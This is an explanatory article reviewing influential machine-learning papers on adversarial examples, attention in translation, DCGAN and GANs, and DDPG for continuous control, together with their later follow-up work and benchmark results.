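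On MNIST, targeted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. This control rules out the explanation that the networks were simply fragile and any change would have had the same effect.

More surprisingly, the same altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained small networks on each half. They altered test images to fool one network and showed them to the others. The table gives the share of these images that the other networks got wrong.

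| Change to the images | Typical size | Same training half, different layer sizes | Other training half, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the first network | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, the change barely transferred to the network trained on other data. When enlarged to 0.1, it fooled that network sixteen times as often as noise of the same size, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. In a separate test across architectures, images altered for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, but images altered for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

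These transfer figures come from small, non-convolutional networks reading digits, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack on one large image classifier would work on another. They also don't explain the effect. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can magnify a change, and the eight limits multiply to about 790,000. That is far too high to rule out adversarial examples, but it does not prove that they exist. The team guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

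### Why small changes add up

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has n inputs and weights of average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 to each input, that is

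1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

No input has moved by more than 0.01, yet the score has moved by 1, which can easily be enough to change the label. If the 1,000 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03, which is why random noise does so little harm.

Neural networks are not linear, but designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If the explanation is right, a single gradient calculation should be enough for an attack:

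r = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The test used ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. When the researchers moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the errors filled a continuous stretch, which counts against the comparison with rational numbers. The explanation also covers transfer, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and the same direction harms them all. When a deep network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The explanation is incomplete, however, because a much less linear model also agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases.

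The attack takes little compute, which made adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered images, a practical defence. This training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only for this one-step attack.

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Gorton and Lewis, who wrote it, suspect that a major cause is superposition, in which features share overlapping directions. Many small changes can then add up to a false signal for a feature that is absent. This would connect the two findings of the 2013 paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that small artificial networks become more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rises, but its authors were hesitant about real networks. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could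 change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so it remains unclear whether superposition affects robustness there or the other way round.

### Who was first

People had been fooling machine learning systems for years before 2013. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when others showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam emails past a linear filter without making them unreadable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. The online version is dated 2017, but they had presented the work in September 2013, three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs.

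Their method also follows the gradient, but it limits the size of the change and makes the classifier as confidently wrong as possible within that limit. They tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. In an early case of transfer, an attacker who could not see the detector but trained a substitute on 100 files did nearly as well.

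Biggio and Roli call the two papers a "parallel discovery" from different starting points. One group wanted to test security software, while the other wanted to see what networks had learned and was surprised that a label could be changed without visibly changing the object. Biggio and Roli are hardly neutral, but the dates support them. ICLR's statement that "Intriguing properties" "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks" is fair for deep networks but too generous for the field as a whole. "Intriguing properties" was new in showing that imperceptible changes to images could fool leading classifiers, and that the same changes could also fool networks with different architectures.

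### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are much harder to fool than they used to be, but the problem remains unsolved. Researchers usually measure robustness with RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each dataset.

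| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Even the best robust ImageNet model gets 38% of images wrong under attack, and it loses 12 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for its robustness. Part of this loss comes from older or smaller designs. Across all the robust ImageNet models, the average loss is 17.9 points compared with the best ordinary model, but 8.5 compared with an ordinary model of the same design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting.

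*Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on three versions of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, ranging from 21 million to 300 million parameters. Without a defence, the attacks cut the score for finding matching images to below 1.6% in all three, so size alone gave no protection.

Robust classifiers may also place the boundaries between categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so this result shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the rest.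 A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Language models have the same kind of weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two open models answered questions about images less accurately after an attack altered the images.

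### How attention works

The 2025 runner-up began with a practical problem in translation. In a sequence-to-sequence network, the design that NeurIPS honoured in 2024, an encoder reads the sentence and passes only a fixed-length list of numbers to a decoder, which writes the translation. The list is the same length for a sentence of 50 words as for a sentence of five, so long sentences lose detail.

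Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by keeping one list of numbers, hⱼ, for each word j of the source sentence. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder, whose current state is sᵢ₋₁, scores every source word for relevance:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

The function a is a small neural network that learns along with the rest. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

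αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The weighted average of the lists is the context vector, which the decoder uses to choose its next word:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

For example, suppose the three words of a source sentence have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The context vector is therefore 0.67h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.09h₃, to which the first word contributes most. The decoder calculates new scores for the next word of the translation because its state has changed.

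Because every step is smooth, the gradient can pass through the weights, so the network could learn which words correspond from pairs of sentences, without anyone labelling the matches. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the order is reversed, the largest weight for "zone" fell on "Area". For the next French words, the largest weight moved back one word at a time.

### Translation with and without attention

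Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English and French text. They trained each kind twice, first on sentences of up to 30 words and then on sentences of up to 50. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, on 3,003 sentences not used in training. Moses was a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase.

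| System | All sentences | Sentences with only known words |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The networks with attention scored about 8 to 9 points higher on the full test set than those without it. The network with attention that had seen only short sentences also beat the one without attention that had seen longer ones. Moses still scored almost five points higher than the best network on the full test set. The best network beat Moses only on sentences made up entirely of the 30,000 most common words in each language, although Moses had also learned from another 418 million words of text in a single language.

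The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The network with attention had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions, with 1,000 units for each, while the network without attention read in one direction with 1,000 units. Some of the gain may therefore come from the better encoder, and the experiment can't show how much. Extra training can't explain the gain, because at the 50-word setting both networks trained for about 110 hours on the same type of chip, and the one with attention made fewer than half as many updates.

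The results by sentence length are better evidence for the bottleneck. Translation quality fell sharply on longer sentences without attention, but the model with attention, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, showed no drop even at 50 words or more. Quality would probably also have fallen with a better encoder that still had to fit the whole sentence into one list.

### From attention to transformers

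ICLR praised the paper for removing the bottleneck, and called attention "a cornerstone of modern deep learning" and the foundation of transformers and large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept the softmax weights and the weighted average. It dropped the recurrent networks that read and wrote one word at a time, so training could process all the words of a text at once. In a transformer, each word attends to other words in the same text, and the score is a simple product of two lists of numbers instead of the output of a small network. This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so the transformer adds information about each word's position.

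The 2014 experiment provided no evidence that attention could work without recurrence, because both of its networks were recurrent. Bahdanau and colleagues did foresee attention's main drawback, the amount of computation it requires. Their network scores every source word for every word it writes, which they thought was acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but might be an obstacle in other tasks. Translating a 20-word sentence into 20 words takes 400 scores. A language model reading 100,000 tokens, with each token attending to all the earlier ones, needs about five billion scores for a single set of attention weights.

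Linear attention avoids this by replacing exp(q·k), where q and k are the two lists being compared, with a product f(q)·f(k). If v is the information stored for each earlier token, the sum the model needs can then be rearranged:

Σⱼ (f(q)·f(kⱼ)) vⱼ = f(q) · Σⱼ f(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ

The sum on the right does not involve q, so the model can keep it as a running total and update it once per token. The total has a fixed size however long the text is, which brings back a form of the old bottleneck, and the model can retain details from far back less precisely. Developers therefore often combine linear and full attention layers. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two Chinese models from 2025, use linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention, which can access every earlier token, in the fourth.

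## Papers that rest on a working demonstration: DCGAN and DDPG

The two 2026 winners used kinds of training that researchers already knew but found too unstable for wide use. DCGAN got one to work for image generators, and DDPG got another to work for networks that control simulated robots. The evidence in both papers is mostly that the method learned when the authors ran it on harder problems than before, and neither paper proves that the training is stable.

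### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Both train on the same objective:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second over noise. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at the optimum the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. For real networks, the objective is not convex in the generator's parameters or concave in the discriminator's, so the usual guarantees of global convergence do not apply, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

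A toy game shows what can go wrong. One player changes a to lower the product ab, while the other changes b to raise it. They balance at a = b = 0, but the gradient steps are

a ← a − ηb and b ← b + ηa

and each pair of steps multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η². The players spiral away from the balance point, however small the learning rate.

GANs also had weak gradients early in training, when the discriminator could easily recognise generated images. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, the gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to its raw score is only 0.01 in magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a gradient of 0.99. This change does not prevent collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image from many different noise inputs.

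### DCGAN's rules

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, were already standard for classification, but attempts to build large GANs from them had failed. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried many designs until they found a family that usually trained stably. They gave five rules:

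- Change the image's resolution with strided convolutions, which learn how to shrink or enlarge it, instead of fixed pooling operations.
- Use batch normalization in both networks. This rescales each unit's input to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch.
- Leave out fully connected hidden layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer.
- In the generator, use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The exception is the output layer, where tanh keeps values between −1 and 1.
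- In the discriminator, use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

These rules came from trial and error. Batch normalization was critical for getting deep generators to learn at all, but using it in every layer made the images oscillate, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer. They trained with Adam, and had to lower its learning rate to 0.0002 and β₁ to 0.5. They did not remove the rules one at a time, so how much each contributed is unclear. Some instability also remained, as groups of filters sometimes collapsed into a single oscillating pattern in long runs.

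### Bedrooms, house numbers and faces

DCGAN's best-known results are 64-by-64-pixel images of bedrooms, generated after training on about three million photographs. The network might have memorized some of those photographs, so Radford and colleagues removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the training set and showed samples after a single pass through it, when memorization was unlikely. After five passes the samples still had repeated noise textures, which suggests that the network had learned too little about the photographs rather than memorized them. Small movements through the noise space also produced smooth changes, such as a wall turning into a window. The researchers did not search for the closest training photographs, because slight shifts in an image easily defeat such a search. Their checks make wholesale copying unlikely, but could have missed a few copied images.

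The evidence is firmer for representation learning, the subject of the paper's title. Radford and colleagues trained a DCGAN on ImageNet without labels, then used its discriminator's activations as input to a simple linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.0% for the best method based on K-means clustering and 84.3% for Exemplar CNN, another method that learns without labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they used only 1,000 labelled images and got an error rate of 22.48%, below the previous best of 23.56%. A network with the same architecture, trained only on the labels, had an error rate of 28.87%. This last figure comes from validation images and the others from test images, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the unlabelled training.

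Radford and colleagues also tried word2vec's arithmetic on faces. They took the noise inputs that produced images of smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral expressions, and added those for men with neutral expressions. The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. This worked reliably only when they averaged the inputs for three examples of each kind. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlap of faces.

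A generator's sample images can look good without revealing what it fails to produce. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured these omissions in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, using images that each combine three digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. The generator produced 693 of them when trained with the classic GAN loss and added penalties to keep training stable, and all 1,000 when trained with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs.

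Radford and colleagues ran one test that partly measured the diversity of the generated images. They used generated MNIST digits as the reference examples for a classifier that labels each new digit by its nearest match. With 50,000 generated digits, the error rate was 2.98%, compared with 3.1% for real digits and 6.28% for digits from an older GAN. A generator that omitted many styles of handwriting would probably have done worse. They ran no such test on bedrooms or faces, so the diversity that ICLR praises in the "diverse, realistic, and complex images" was judged largely by eye.

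### What GANs are still used for

The newer techniques ICLR means are diffusion models, and it honours DCGAN as a key step in establishing the field of image generation. DCGAN's rules were a combination that worked in 2015, but they were not general laws. Huang and colleagues note that StyleGAN, the most popular later family of GANs, still resembled DCGAN once they removed its extra tricks. Their own replacement, R3GAN, changes three of the five rules. It drops batch normalization, which they say often cripples GAN training, changes resolution with simple interpolation instead of strided convolutions, and uses leaky ReLU and no tanh in the generator. On faces of 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75 on a standard measure of distance from real images, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

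In 2025 and 2026, developers often used a discriminator to speed up diffusion models. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video models, includes fast versions that need 16 network runs per video instead of 100. This reduction lowered visual quality somewhat, so the developers then trained the faster model against a discriminator to recover it. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses a GAN loss to restore damaged video in one step, and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes many similar systems. Researchers also still use GANs where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies R3GAN to images of embryos.

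### Why Q-learning fails with continuous actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after that action, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each later step. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, could do this easily because a joystick has only a few positions.

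A motor can apply any torque within a range, so finding the best action would take a separate optimisation at every moment. Dividing the range into fixed settings does not help much, because an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. With ten settings per joint, it has ten million.

In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) avoided the search by training a second network. The actor, μ(s), outputs an action directly, and the critic, Q(s, a), estimates its value. This design came from the deterministic policy gradient of 2014, which three of the DDPG authors had helped to develop. The design was unstable with large neural networks, so DDPG added two techniques from DQN, the replay buffer and target networks.

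At each step the agent acts, with some added noise:

a = μ(s) + noise

It stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer, which holds a million such records. Training draws 64 at random, because consecutive moments are too alike to make a good batch. For each record, the critic's target is

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

where Q′ and μ′ are the target networks, slowly changing copies of the critic and actor. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a next value of 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (Q(s, a) − y)², so an estimate of 10 would move up towards 10.9.

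The actor's parameters θ then move in the direction

∇J ≈ average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s)

where J is the expected total reward. The first factor shows how the value changes with the action, and the second how the action changes with θ. If slightly more torque would raise the critic's estimate, the actor learns to apply slightly more torque.

Without the copies, every change to the critic would also shift its own target. The copies follow the trained networks by

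θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

with τ = 0.001, so they take about 700 steps to close half of a gap. The exploration noise is correlated over time, so that a limb keeps pushing in one direction long enough to move. Lillicrap and colleagues also used batch normalization, because positions and speeds come in different units, and trained both networks with Adam.

### DDPG against a planner

Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on simulated tasks such as balancing poles, gripping objects and running. They scored it on a scale where random actions get 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator's physics gets 1. The table summarises five runs on each of the 26 physics tasks they scored this way.

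| Method | Mean score over all tasks | Tasks where the average run beat the planner | Tasks where the best run beat the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, from positions and speeds | 0.72 | 2 | 10 |
| DDPG, from pixels | 0.50 | 2 | 8 |
| Without target networks, from positions and speeds | 0.22 | 1 | 6 |

The last row is the older algorithm with a replay buffer and batch normalization, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.72 is good evidence that target networks help. Other runs without batch normalization showed that DDPG needed both target networks and batch normalization to do well across all the tasks. It used the same settings throughout, apart from the noise in a racing game, and needed at most 2.5 million steps of experience, about a twentieth of what DQN needed for Atari.

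The planner is a strong but imperfect baseline, since it looked only 250 to 600 milliseconds ahead. The abstract's claim that DDPG "robustly solves" more than 20 tasks is too strong. On a task of hitting a puck with a seven-jointed arm, the best run scored 1.74 and the average was 0.30. In the racing game, some runs completed the circuit and others never learned to drive sensibly.

### Was DDPG the first?

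According to ICLR, earlier methods required engineers to design the features describing a robot's state by hand, or to divide its movements into discrete steps. ICLR calls DDPG "the first algorithm to successfully address both limitations".

Earlier work makes this claim hard to accept as written. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015), first posted five months before DDPG, trained a network that turned camera images and joint readings into continuous torques. The network ran on a real robot, which screwed caps onto bottles and hung up coat hangers, whereas every DDPG task was simulated. Unlike DDPG, the method needed to know the full state during training, including where the objects were. But Lillicrap and colleagues themselves cite work from 2014 in which others evolved networks to drive from pixels in the same racing game, where steering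 is continuous.

DDPG seems to have been the first method to learn continuous control from reward alone across such a wide range of tasks, with either pixels or simple measurements as input and almost no change of settings. That breadth probably did more for its influence than being first on any one task.

### Unstable scores and inflated values

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing DDPG's performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with the same network sizes for the actor, and got average scores of 5,579, 2,845 and 850. Even with one version, five runs with different random seeds gave an average of 5,037 with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. DDPG beat three rival algorithms on HalfCheetah but came last on the other three tasks, so researchers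 could make it look good or bad by choosing the task. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) also reports that careful tuning did not make DDPG stable.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, identified one cause. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5, and choosing the action with the higher estimate overstates its value by 0.5 on average. DDPG's actor follows the critic's gradient towards high estimates rather than comparing a list of actions, and the critic then learns from those estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this causes overestimation under mild assumptions and measured it in two tasks.

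Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It also updates the actor less often and adds a little noise to the target action, so that the actor can't exploit a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. The table shows the highest average scores over ten runs.

| Task | DDPG, public version | DDPG, re-tuned | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
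| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

Most of the gain on HalfCheetah came from re-tuning, but re-tuning did not help on Ant, a four-legged robot. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested the parts separately, adding only the second critic to re-tuned DDPG raised the Ant score from 564 to 3,819. They also found that DDPG's correlated exploration noise was no better than independent noise.

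### Descendants in robotics

Few roboticists now use DDPG in its original form, though *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) still tries to improve it. Its closest relatives in current use are TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC also has critics and a replay buffer, but its actor chooses actions partly at random. For legged robots, the standard method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), according to Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) in *Bridging the Gap*. PPO discards old experience, which matters little when thousands of simulated robots supply new experience at once.

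Methods related to DDPG have recently begun to catch up by using the same kind of simulation. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained a controller with TD3 and ran it on a full-size humanoid, to their knowledge the first such result for a method that reuses old experience. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) then used either TD3 or SAC to train humanoids to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on a single graphics chip, much faster than with PPO. With *FlashSAC* (2026), a real humanoid could climb stairs after four hours of training in simulation, compared with nearly twenty for PPO. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026), in which robots move objects as well as themselves, also used TD3 to train all its policies, taking 20 to 90 minutes for each.

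In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), PPO outscored both SAC and TD3 at making a simulated humanoid imitate 13 movements, with about 1,530 against 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. All three used the same reward and settings file, which may have suited PPO better. *FastTD3* found that a robot trained with TD3 moved its arms abruptly under a reward tuned for PPO, while one trained with PPO walked too slowly under a reward tuned for TD3.

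Reusing experience is more valuable on real robots, where every trial takes time and can cause damage. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes how SAC, after training in simulation, continued to learn on three physical robots. *RL Token* (2026) uses a similar actor and critic to refine a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Its replay buffer combines attempts by the large model, attempts by the learner, and corrections by human operators. PPO could not readily use this mixture.
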